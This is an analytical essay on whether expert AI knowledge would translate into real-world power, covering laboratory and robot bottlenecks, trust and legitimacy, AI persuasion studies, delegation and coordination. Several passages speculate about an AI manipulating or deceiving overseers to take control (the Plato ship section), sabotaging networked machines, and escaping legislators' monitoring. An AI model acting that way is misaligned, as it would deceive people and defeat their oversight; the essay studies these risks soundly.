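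Even a success rate of 11 percent can save a laboratory many tests. If each design independently has a chance p of binding, the chance that at least one of N designs binds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To be 90 percent sure of a success, a laboratory would have to test about 230 designs if p were 1 percent, 20 if p were 11 percent, and four if p were 50 percent. Better design therefore replaces a great deal of laboratory work, but not all of it. Customers would want at least one test even if the designer were perfect, and testing takes just as long when the design is good.

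A protein can bind to its target without changing the target's activity, as Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI*. Researchers would still have to find out whether these proteins bind to anything else, how stable they are and what they do in living tissue. Any intended as medicines would then need clinical trials like Moderna's. Some scientists quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI replies that the model proposed two sequences for one new shape that differed at 44 positions, and both seemed to bind.

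Automated laboratories can take over some of the handling. In 2023 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described one, the A-Lab, in which robot arms mixed powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements of the product, while software decided what to try next. Its builders reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that it had made nothing new, because the software had misread the measurements. Robots had made handling easy in that laboratory, but good judgment about the results was still scarce. The furnaces also took as long to heat a powder as they would have if people had done the handling. This is why Amodei counts the speed of the outside world among the factors that limit intelligence.

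Most laboratories have less machinery than that. People did the bench work even for Robin, the system that proposed the glaucoma drug for macular degeneration.

### Robots at the end of 2026

An AI that could direct millions of capable robots would need fewer people. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The true number is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts of 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 for the first half of the year, the last for Chinese makers alone. Factories also use more than four million industrial robots, but most are arms that repeat a few movements in one place.

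Counterpoint estimated that humanoid shipments grew by close to 300 percent in the first half of the year, which means they nearly quadrupled. If makers shipped 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and quadrupled shipments every year, they would have shipped about 18 million by the end of 2030, or one for every 200 workers in the world. That would be plenty to staff the factories and laboratories of one determined company, but far too few to replace human labour in general.

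At present, the robots' tasks matter more than their number. Most of the growth in 2026 came from robots that greet, guide and entertain people in shops and parks. One theme-park company expects to have about 1,000 by the end of the year. Counterpoint says their use in factories and warehouses is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects faster growth there in the first half of 2027. If humanoids could already do a warehouse worker's job reliably, warehouses would presumably outbid theme parks for them. So the shortage seems to be of skill as much as of robots. That lends some support to Kording's reader, who suspected that better AI would quickly enlarge the physical sector.

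Existing factories may also increase the supply of robot bodies faster than the history of robotics suggests. Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) describes Chinese makers of heated towel rails, vacuum-cleaner motors and phones that now produce robot parts. One motor company's robot business grew by 115 percent in a year but was still only 0.77 percent of sales. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in the industry's success, but that small share makes the account more believable. It also means that much manufacturing capacity hasn't yet switched. AgiBot, the largest maker, was more cautious in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It called building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains and maintenance entirely separate challenges, and only the first is mainly a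 problem of design.

### Electricity and chips

An AI also needs hardware and electricity to think at all. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency doesn't expect companies to build them all. Advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment are also scarce. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) adds that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, while new transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

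These limits are real, and someone who knows how a transformer works still has to get one. Yet physical capacity can grow fast when investors are eager. In the same outlook, the agency estimates that the capacity of the 93 data centres it tracks that were designed for AI rose tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts. Builders did this with ordinary cranes and crews and a huge amount of money. Capacity at these sites grew far faster than capital does in the American economy as a whole, although one favoured industry can grow by drawing labour and equipment away from others, which a whole economy can't do.

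Knowledge also lets AI do more with each unit of electricity. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that better software and hardware have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. If electricity use doubles over five years, it grows only about 15 percent a year, so most of the increase in what AI can do would come from better methods. However, people respond by giving AI harder work, and the agency notes that generating video or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a simple question. Electricity therefore limits the number of demanding jobs AI systems can do at once much more than it limits the difficulty of any one job.

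### Ways round the shortage of hands

Simulation can replace some experiments. Aircraft designers test many wing shapes on a computer for each one they put in a wind tunnel, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, predicts structures that might otherwise take a laboratory months to determine. Fukuyama's claim that no superintelligence could simulate its way past trial and failure is therefore too strong if he means every kind of trial. But AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 structures measured in laboratories over about half a century, and simulations are least reliable where such measurements are few. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value, since nobody knows whether a better score means a more useful protein. The Livermore physicists faced the same limit. They considered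 their design credible without a test explosion, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

Many machines already take instructions over a network, including machine tools, warehouse conveyors and parts of the electricity grid. An AI with permission to use them does not need a body of its own. Much equipment still cannot be operated this way. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI, and that poorly digitalised machines were another. A networked lathe also needs someone to supply metal and repair it, and its owner can disconnect it.

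Without permission, it is easier to damage a machine over a network than to use it constructively. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Most analysts attribute it to American and Israeli agencies, which reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. The site had no direct connection to the internet, so someone probably had to carry the worm in, perhaps without knowing it. The attack therefore needed equipment and people as well as knowledge, but far less equipment and far fewer people than building an enrichment plant. A shortage of physical means thus protects people less well against sabotage than against an AI trying to build something.

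Hiring people is the most general way to get physical work done, and every organisation in this section did it. OpenAI had Onava test its proteins. Moderna paid one contractor to help make its vaccine and another to fill the vials. An AI with money and an email address can do the same on a small scale, as Luna did. But people work at human speed, and there may not be enough of them with the right equipment. When Moderna needed more vials filled, it could bid for existing filling lines, but it couldn't get another line that week by offering more money. People can also refuse the work or ask what it is for.

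Workers sometimes don't ask what their work is for. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, by Wellerstein's count, and most of them did not know what they were making. Operators at Oak Ridge watched dials and turned knobs for months without being told why. An employer can evidently recruit many workers while keeping its purpose secret, but this employer was the United States government in wartime, and the operators were willing to take its word that the work mattered.

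## Trust and legitimacy: being believed and being obeyed

The operators at Oak Ridge believed their employer and accepted its right to give them orders. *Trust* is the willingness to rely on someone expected to be competent and honest. *Legitimacy* is the general belief that someone has the right to give orders or make decisions. A patient can trust her doctor completely and still refuse an operation, because the doctor has no right to impose it. A driver who thinks the town councillors are incompetent can still pay a parking fine. The sceptic doubts that knowing more would quickly bring an AI either trust or legitimacy.

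### Hobbes and Plato on unrecognised knowledge

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines a man's power as his present means of obtaining some future good. He thinks the greatest human power is that of many people who have agreed to let one person use their strength. So he counts anything that draws followers as power, including generosity with money, a reputation for prudence and even good looks. He considers the sciences only small powers because few people have them, those people know only a few things, and nobody can recognise scientific knowledge without already having a good deal of it.

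A model with expert knowledge of many fields isn't limited to a few, as a human expert is, and if anyone can consult it, expertise becomes much less rare. But knowledge is still hard to recognise. Someone who doesn't know tax law can't tell an excellent answer about it from a merely fluent one, so a model that improves from fluent to excellent may look no better to her.

Hobbes makes an exception for fortification and engines of war, because they contribute to defence and victory. People can see that a wall has held without knowing any geometry. He complains that they still credit the craftsman and forget the mathematics behind the work, mistaking the midwife for the mother. He also counts success as power, because it gives a man a reputation for wisdom or luck, which makes others fear him or rely on him. So knowledge can bring power when people who lack it can see its results, though someone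 else may get the credit. With an AI, the credit would often go to the company that sells it.

Ignorance doesn't stop people from deferring to others, either. Hobbes says in the next chapter that people who don't understand causes have to rely on someone they think is wiser than they are, and "see not why he should deceive them". They may choose badly, since they can judge only who seems wise. This is why Hobbes counts eloquence as a power and calls it "seeming prudence".

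Plato made a similar complaint in the *Republic* some two thousand years earlier. He imagines a ship whose owner is big and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation. They beg the owner to let them steer, drug him or get him drunk, and they call anyone who helps them take control a master mariner. They dismiss the one man who understands the stars and winds as a useless stargazer. Plato blames the sailors, because he thinks it unnatural for a navigator to beg them to let him steer.

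The sailors win because they are skilled at managing the owner, but nobody on the ship has both that skill and navigation. A system with expert knowledge in many fields would know navigation and also most of what people have written about flattering, bargaining with and deceiving shipowners. It wouldn't share the navigator's scruple about asking for the helm unless its developers had given it one. It might still be bad at managing the owner, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, Claudius, was with its customers.

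### Weber on why people obey

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber gives three grounds on which people accept commands as legitimate. People obey a king because his family has always ruled, a prophet because they believe he has extraordinary gifts, and a tax inspector because the law gives the office its powers. Knowledge is not one of the three. The prophet's authority, which Weber calls charismatic, comes closest to Hobbes's power of success, because followers drift away from a leader who stops bringing them benefits. An AI with a spectacular record might acquire some authority of this kind.

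Yet Weber also described bureaucracy as domination through knowledge. He thought a minister facing trained officials was like an amateur facing experts, and that officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Only the minister has the legal right to give orders, but the officials draft the orders the minister signs. An AI in a ministry could be in the same position as the officials. It would need no legitimacy of its own as long as someone with legitimacy kept signing the orders it drafted.

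Political philosophers more often ask whether superior knowledge *should* give anyone authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) reviews their answers. David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone who knows best has a right to rule. John Rawls held that those in power must be able to justify its use with reasons accessible to all citizens, which a system cannot do if nobody can follow its reasoning. These are good arguments against obeying an AI merely because it knows more. But step 4 of the sceptical argument is a prediction about whether people will obey, and plenty of rulers have kept power without meeting Rawls's standard.

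### Are the cleverest people in charge?

Patel's remark that physicists don't run the world was only an impression, but Swedish data can test it. For decades, Sweden's army examined nearly every man at about 18. The men took a cognitive test, and psychologists interviewed them about traits such as persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Researchers can link the scores to the men's later careers. The cognitive test measures reasoning more than knowledge, so the results are mainly evidence about intelligence.

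*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive scores and wages of 59,000 men. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them, a kind of dip that Kording and Marinescu count as evidence of saturation. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) studied 1.3 million men, including 26,000 who had run companies. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used records of more than 200,000 people who stood for national or local office between 1982 and 2010, with army scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980.

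| Group of Swedish men | Cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Share of men with lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors (average) | 0.68 | about 75% |
| Members of parliament (average) | 0.84 | about 80% |
| Chief executives of large companies (median) | about 0.95 | 83% |
| Earners above €60,000 (average) | about 1 | about 84% |

In each row of the table, one figure comes from the study and the other follows from it if scores have a bell-shaped distribution. The men in these positions were clearly above average but seldom exceptional, so Patel is right that the top jobs don't go to whoever reasons best. Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with other professions. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores. Academic economists and political scientists came next and had the most years of education, but scored among the lowest on the leadership interview. These academics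 resemble Patel's physicists, and their years of study make them the best evidence here about knowledge as distinct from intelligence.

The evidence for Patel's guess about height is weaker, at least for chief executives. The median head of a large company was taller than 74 percent of men, but he outscored 83 percent on the cognitive test and 92 percent on the interview. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chances of running a company of any size. The interview score got a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent.

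A man in the top 12 percent of cognitive ability scores was also nearly eight times as likely to be chief executive of a large company as a man in the bottom 75 percent. The top group made up 38 percent of these chief executives, and the bottom group made up 31 percent. Most able men still didn't get such a job, since there are very few. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 lower-level managers had a better combination of the three traits than the median chief executive did.

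Family background might explain both politicians' higher ability and their election to office, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings. The gap in scores between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap between elected politicians and the population. Ability seems to help people win office even among those who grew up in the same home.

The plateau among top earners may be specific to Sweden or to how the researchers measured it. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary note based on similar records from Finland, found that the relation between ability and earnings became steeper towards the top. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings scored on average at about the 68th percentile of the cognitive test, and men in the top 1 percent at the 80th. Terviö called the difference between the two countries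 a mystery. Pay is also an imperfect stand-in for authority. In Keuschnigg's study, differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023).

Even if ability and influence were only weakly correlated among people, that would be poor evidence about a system far outside the human range. Suppose a person's influence equals 0.3 times their ability, in standard deviations, plus the effect of everything else, such as luck, family and charm. If that effect has a standard deviation of 0.95, the correlation between ability and influence is about 0.3. Someone two standard deviations above average in ability gains 0.6 from it, which ordinary bad luck can wipe out. A system 20 standard deviations above average would gain 6, which is more than luck gives almost anyone. The correlation in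 this example is weak because people differ so little in ability compared with everything else that affects their influence.

The calculation assumes that the straight line continues far beyond the people in the data, and nobody knows whether it does. The Swedish army gave its highest score to the top 4 percent of men, so its records can't distinguish a bright engineer from a genius, and they include no one with expert knowledge of hundreds of fields. Patel's observation therefore holds up for the people in the data, but the data give very little support for extending it to AI.

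### A record of being right

People who can't follow an adviser's reasoning can still check whether the advice turned out well. Suppose a factory owner wants to know whether a new forecasting system is right 90 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time, and she starts by giving the higher rate a 10 percent chance. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. After 10 forecasts, 9 of them correct, she should be about 52 percent sure that the system is right 90 percent of the time. After 20 forecasts, 18 of them correct, she should be about 91 percent sure.

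Building such a record takes less than five months if the system forecasts next week's orders, but about a quarter of a century if it makes one forecast a year about how an investment will turn out in five years. An AI can shorten the wait by advising thousands of factories at once, if their owners share the results. It can also build a record quickly where computers can check the answers, as in mathematics. Its record would grow slowly on a subject like pension reform, where results take decades and economists disagree about what caused them.

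A track record is better evidence of competence than of honesty, because an adviser who planned to deceive a client once, about something important, would do best to be right about everything else until then. Rost discusses Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already had reason to do. People needn't understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its track record for themselves. Rost doubts that they could if its abilities were far beyond theirs.

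People also treat machines' mistakes differently from human ones. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. Those who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even though it had outperformed the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. People may therefore trust a system more than a human adviser at first but lose that trust faster, which would make the factory owner's 20 forecasts an optimistic estimate.

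### Changing minds with facts

An AI might not need a long track record if it could change people's minds in a single conversation. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) with almost 77,000 British adults and 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

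The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The density of checkable claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less, adding less than one point on average. A model that combined the most persuasive techniques moved people by about 16 points, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

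This is good evidence that a large stock of knowledge helps a system persuade. Few human campaigners could produce relevant facts about any of 707 issues on demand. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and about 30 percent of the claims produced by the most persuasive combination of methods were inaccurate. People could seldom check a claim during a conversation, so it only had to sound like knowledge, which fits Hobbes's phrase "seeming prudence".

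The same techniques produced more claims and more careless ones, so the experiment doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Accurate claims can also persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each participant believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2 percent of a sample of the model's claims true.

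Voters' opinions of candidates are harder to change in some countries than in others. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in three countries. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about ten points. Here too the models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any.

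These volunteers had agreed to talk to a machine, whereas most voters can close the chat window. A rival campaign can also use a model, and the two effects might largely cancel out. Even an AI that succeeded would lack legitimacy. A model that persuades a million people to support a tax cut has no right to set taxes, and those people may not think it should. It would have gained influence over whoever does set them, as lobbyists do without holding office.

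### Handing over decisions

People may also let an AI make decisions because it is cheap or convenient, even if it has not persuaded them of anything. When Luna dismissed the employee at Andon Market in August 2026, the dismissal did not depend on whether the employee thought a machine had the right to do it. Luna was using the authority of Andon Labs, the legal employer, much as Weber's officials used the minister's.

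Businesses were already handing a great deal of work to AI by 2025. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 classified 77 percent of business use of Claude through its programming interface as automation, where the model does a task instead of working on it with a person. In Claude's consumer app, the share of conversations in which people handed over a task rose from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Much of this was work such as writing code, which gives the model no authority over anyone. The figures are evidence that people are willing to delegate, but they don't measure how much power people have delegated.

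Governments have gone further in a few cases. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, named a virtual assistant, Diella, as minister for public procurement and promised that it would keep corruption out of public tenders. But legal responsibility stayed with a person voters could remove, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

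ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency had used AI to find contracts that the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The system read only the opening pages of each contract and marked more than 2,000 for cancellation. It valued some at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. Officials made the final decisions, and had cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts by then. A list like this has power even when officials can reject any item on it, because it directs their attention to the contracts it includes.

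Courts have trusted a machine that had no expertise. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system that showed money missing from their branches. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little access to such evidence.

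Horizon supports the sceptic's view that knowledge isn't what gives a system authority, but it also makes that view much less reassuring. If people can give authority to a system with very little knowledge, they can also give it to one with a great deal. The scarcity of trust and legitimacy will therefore protect people only if they are careful about what they trust and accept as legitimate.

Knowledge may matter more when people want to take back authority they have delegated. Legislatures often delegate decisions to central banks, courts and regulators. According to Rost, this works because the legislature can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and revoke their powers. If an AI understood the legislators far better than they understood it, they would have trouble monitoring it and might not know when to revoke its powers, even if they had a clear legal right to. This problem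 has not yet arisen with Luna, whose bad decisions are easy to spot in the accounts.

### When the government asks researchers to stop

Late in 2026, people with authority tried to restrain people with knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

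The government had already tried to slow the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked both companies some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research. Any further work was to be confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, traces the private talks back to the summer. It reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It was unclear whether all of them had paused. To interstice, the most interesting detail was that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier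 models.

Anthropic and OpenAI made some concessions to the government. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, withheld their methods, and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. But they did not announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says this appears to confirm that the tests are continuing.

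By these accounts, the NSA asked for a pause but did not order one, so the episode doesn't show how much the government could have enforced. Legislators could pass a law, and officials could withhold contracts. Even without an order, the agency seems to have had some influence over which models the companies released and what they published, though it knew less than the companies did about what the models could do.

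The findings also prompted the NSA to warn the public sooner than the companies had expected and to urge a quick move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Officials probably believed the companies quickly because the NSA employs mathematicians who can judge such claims. Hobbes's obstacle is much smaller when the listener already knows the science. A ministry with no cryptographers would have had to trust the companies without checking the claims itself.

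The companies gained this influence, not their models. Nothing in the joint statement or the press reports suggests that a model had any say in whether to pause, whom to tell or what to publish. The NSA's influence is also limited, because it depends on American companies being willing to listen. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, and they could not expect a laboratory in Beijing to stop at the NSA's request.

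## Coordination: known solutions that are not carried out

*Coordination* is getting many people or systems to act together towards one result. An American AI company and a laboratory in Beijing might both prefer that nobody learn to break encryption, yet both continue the research because stopping alone would only let the other get there first. Trust would help, since each side could then believe the other's promise to stop. But people who trust each other completely can still fail to coordinate. Two honest neighbours may never repair the road they share because one uses it daily, the other uses it twice a year, and they can't agree how to split the bill. Even people who want the same thing can fail because of timing, as when a phone call between friends cuts out and both ring back at once and get the engaged tone.

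### Water for poor cities

Fukuyama heard an engineer from a leading AI firm suggest that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama sees the obstacles as other people rather than engineering, and writes that the city lacks "an implementation plan". Residents don't want to pay more for water. Unionised workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the streets dug up. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices, and are ready to use violence against anyone who interferes.

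A plan is a kind of knowledge, so if a workable plan exists, the example weakens the case for knowledge less than Fukuyama intends. A workable plan exists if some arrangement would leave everyone who can block the new system better off. Suppose the system is worth $10 million a year to a city and would cost its water workers $1 million a year in wages. The city could pay the workers that million and still be $9 million a year better off. The workers might refuse because the city could stop paying once the machines were running, but the city could pay them in advance or promise to shrink the workforce only as people retire. People who know about institutions have solved similar design problems. The gangs are a harder case, because paying them to stop would encourage other armed groups to demand money too.

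Phnom Penh, Cambodia, got past most of these obstacles. In the 1970s the Khmer Rouge killed many of the country's skilled people and forced others into farm work, and the city's water utility practically stopped operating. *Water Supply of Phnom Penh* (Biswas and Tortajada, 2009) reports that by 1992 the utility's treatment plants produced 63,000 cubic metres a day, down from a capacity of 140,000. Residents had made thousands of unauthorised connections and underground tanks. Piped water reached only about a fifth of residents, for ten hours a day, and 72 percent of it brought in no revenue. About fourteen years later it reached more than 90 percent of residents around the clock, and only 6 percent of it brought in no revenue.

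The turnaround began in 1993 under a new general director, Ek Sonn Chan. He dismissed corrupt staff, installed meters, made people pay their bills and legalised the unauthorised connections. Development Asia's *How Phnom Penh Improved Water Services Through Pricing Reforms* treats new prices as central to the reform. Heavy users paid a higher rate, and poor households got help paying for connections. Residents had been unwilling to pay for bad water, and without their payments the authority couldn't afford to improve it. Kuwajima (2016), in *Deciphering Capacity Development through the Lenses of “Pockets of Effectiveness”*, describes how better service and public trust then reinforced each other until people were used to paying. Revenue from customers and money from foreign donors also made the finance minister's objection less important. The customer base grew ninefold, so the utility could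 automate a good deal without dismissing many people.

Other parts of the success had little to do with knowing the right policy. Kuwajima credits leaders who wanted a visible reform, a manager who could communicate, and political allies who protected him from interference. Ek Sonn Chan says that a general who didn't want a meter put a gun to his head, and that he came back with armed men and cut off the general's water.

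Copying the formal arrangements would not have been enough either. The World Bank (2024) lists autonomy for the utility among the conditions for success, along with prices that cover costs, fair service, and the involvement of staff and civil society. But the authority had already been autonomous from 1988 to 1991, and the city took back control because the authority lost money every year. Cambodia was under trade sanctions at the time, so this was hardly a fair test of autonomy. Kuwajima thinks the legal autonomy granted at the end of 1996 worked because Ek Sonn Chan had already built a team of managers and got them used to following rules. This knowledge was largely tacit and local, and it took years to build.

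People overcame such obstacles in one of the poorest countries in Asia, so Fukuyama is too pessimistic if he means that nobody can. His doubt about knowledge holds up better. Phnom Penh's methods have been published, yet Kuwajima reports that patronage still weakens most of the Cambodian public sector. She also cites the World Bank's evaluation of its own civil service reforms, which found improvement in fewer than half of the poorest borrowing countries, even though the bank didn't lack expert advice. An AI with expert breadth could have helped Ek Sonn Chan set prices and trace leaks, and might have shortened the decade the work took. He would still have needed political backing, which most other reform plans didn't get.

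### Why ability pays societies more than individuals

Phnom Penh's water authority made its whole city better off, but none of its engineers became powerful by knowing how to treat water. Patel makes a similar point about intelligence, drawing on the economist Garett Jones (not the Jones who studied patents). According to Patel, IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals, but national IQ correlates strongly with how well countries do. He argues that smarter societies cooperate more, save more, and can organise projects as large as building space shuttles and semiconductors.

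If an engineer's idea raises her own output by one unit and that of each of 1,000 colleagues by a hundredth of a unit, her colleagues gain ten units in total. A survey of individual incomes would therefore miss most of what her ability is worth. Knowledge, like Romer's recipes, is especially likely to spread in this way.

In 1812 Trevithick, Patel's example of the unrewarded inventor, installed one of his steam engines at a Cornish tin and copper mine and did not patent the design. Cornish mines had just begun to publish monthly figures on how much water each engine pumped per bushel of coal, so engineers could see which designs worked best and copy them. Over about thirty years the average engine became roughly three times as efficient, partly because the reports let engineers build on each other's experiments. The mine owners gained far more from this than Trevithick did.

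The national data are much weaker than the Cornish figures. Much of the research uses estimates collected by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and estimated others from their neighbours' scores. When Jelte Wicherts and other psychologists reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, they found an average IQ of about 80, while Lynn had put it below 70. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because better food and schooling raise test scores and rich countries can afford more of both. International school tests provide better data and also correlate with economic growth, but the cause is still uncertain, and the tests measure both reasoning and schooling.

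The argument about spillovers doesn't depend on Lynn's numbers. If it is right, a lone inventor is a poor guide to what a large population of AI systems could do, and much depends on how well those systems work with each other and with people.

### More code, but not many more products

Software companies are the best place to study this so far, because they adopted AI early and record every step of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table combines the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

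| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a shared project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. In the production function used earlier, this corresponds to a ρ of −3, far below the −0.67 that Kording and Marinescu borrowed from manufacturing. At ρ = −3, unlimited AI-written code would raise output by only 26 percent. This is close to the 30 percent rise in releases partly by luck, because the equal weights in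 that function were only an illustration and Demirer and colleagues' own model has several stages.

This is some of the best evidence for step 2 of the sceptical argument, since it comes from AI and human effort in the same line of work. However, the developers chose when to adopt the tools, and most of the data cover public projects rather than companies' internal software. There may also be limits beyond review. The number of new apps rose in four large app stores, though barely in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people need more time to find them.

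One company got around the limits of human review by leaving more of its code to AI review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests with AI. They reached that target in the tenth month. By then the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

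The shortage of reviewers was therefore partly due to company policy, which managers could relax. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests no sudden fall in quality, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same problem at other organisations and describes a dispute between developers who think human review is holding AI back and those who think a person must remain accountable for every change. The software company StrongDM forbids human review of code altogether in its instructions for AI agents.

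### Would copies of one AI do better?

If people are the slow part, an AI could give the work to copies of itself, as some of Patel's readers suggested. The copies would share goals, might exchange information in moments, and would have no rivalries or careers to protect. Some people add that AIs could verify each other's intentions by reading each other's code, although an AI would also need proof that the code it had read was the code actually running.

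*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that many agents working together produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. But a team working on a proof can tell when it has succeeded, and teams of agents have done less well in experiments on tasks where success is harder to judge.

Identical agents can find it harder to coordinate, because they reason alike and so tend to make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had copies of a model choose between two servers, one able to finish six jobs in a round and the other two. Each agent had one job and couldn't see what the others were choosing. In one test nine agents remained, and all of them learned that the larger server had just come back into service. In every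 run with Claude Haiku 5.5 and a full explanation of how the server could recover, all nine chose it, so they finished six jobs when eight were possible. Any one of them could have switched to the smaller server and been certain to finish its job. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, agents running two other models spread out and finished more jobs.

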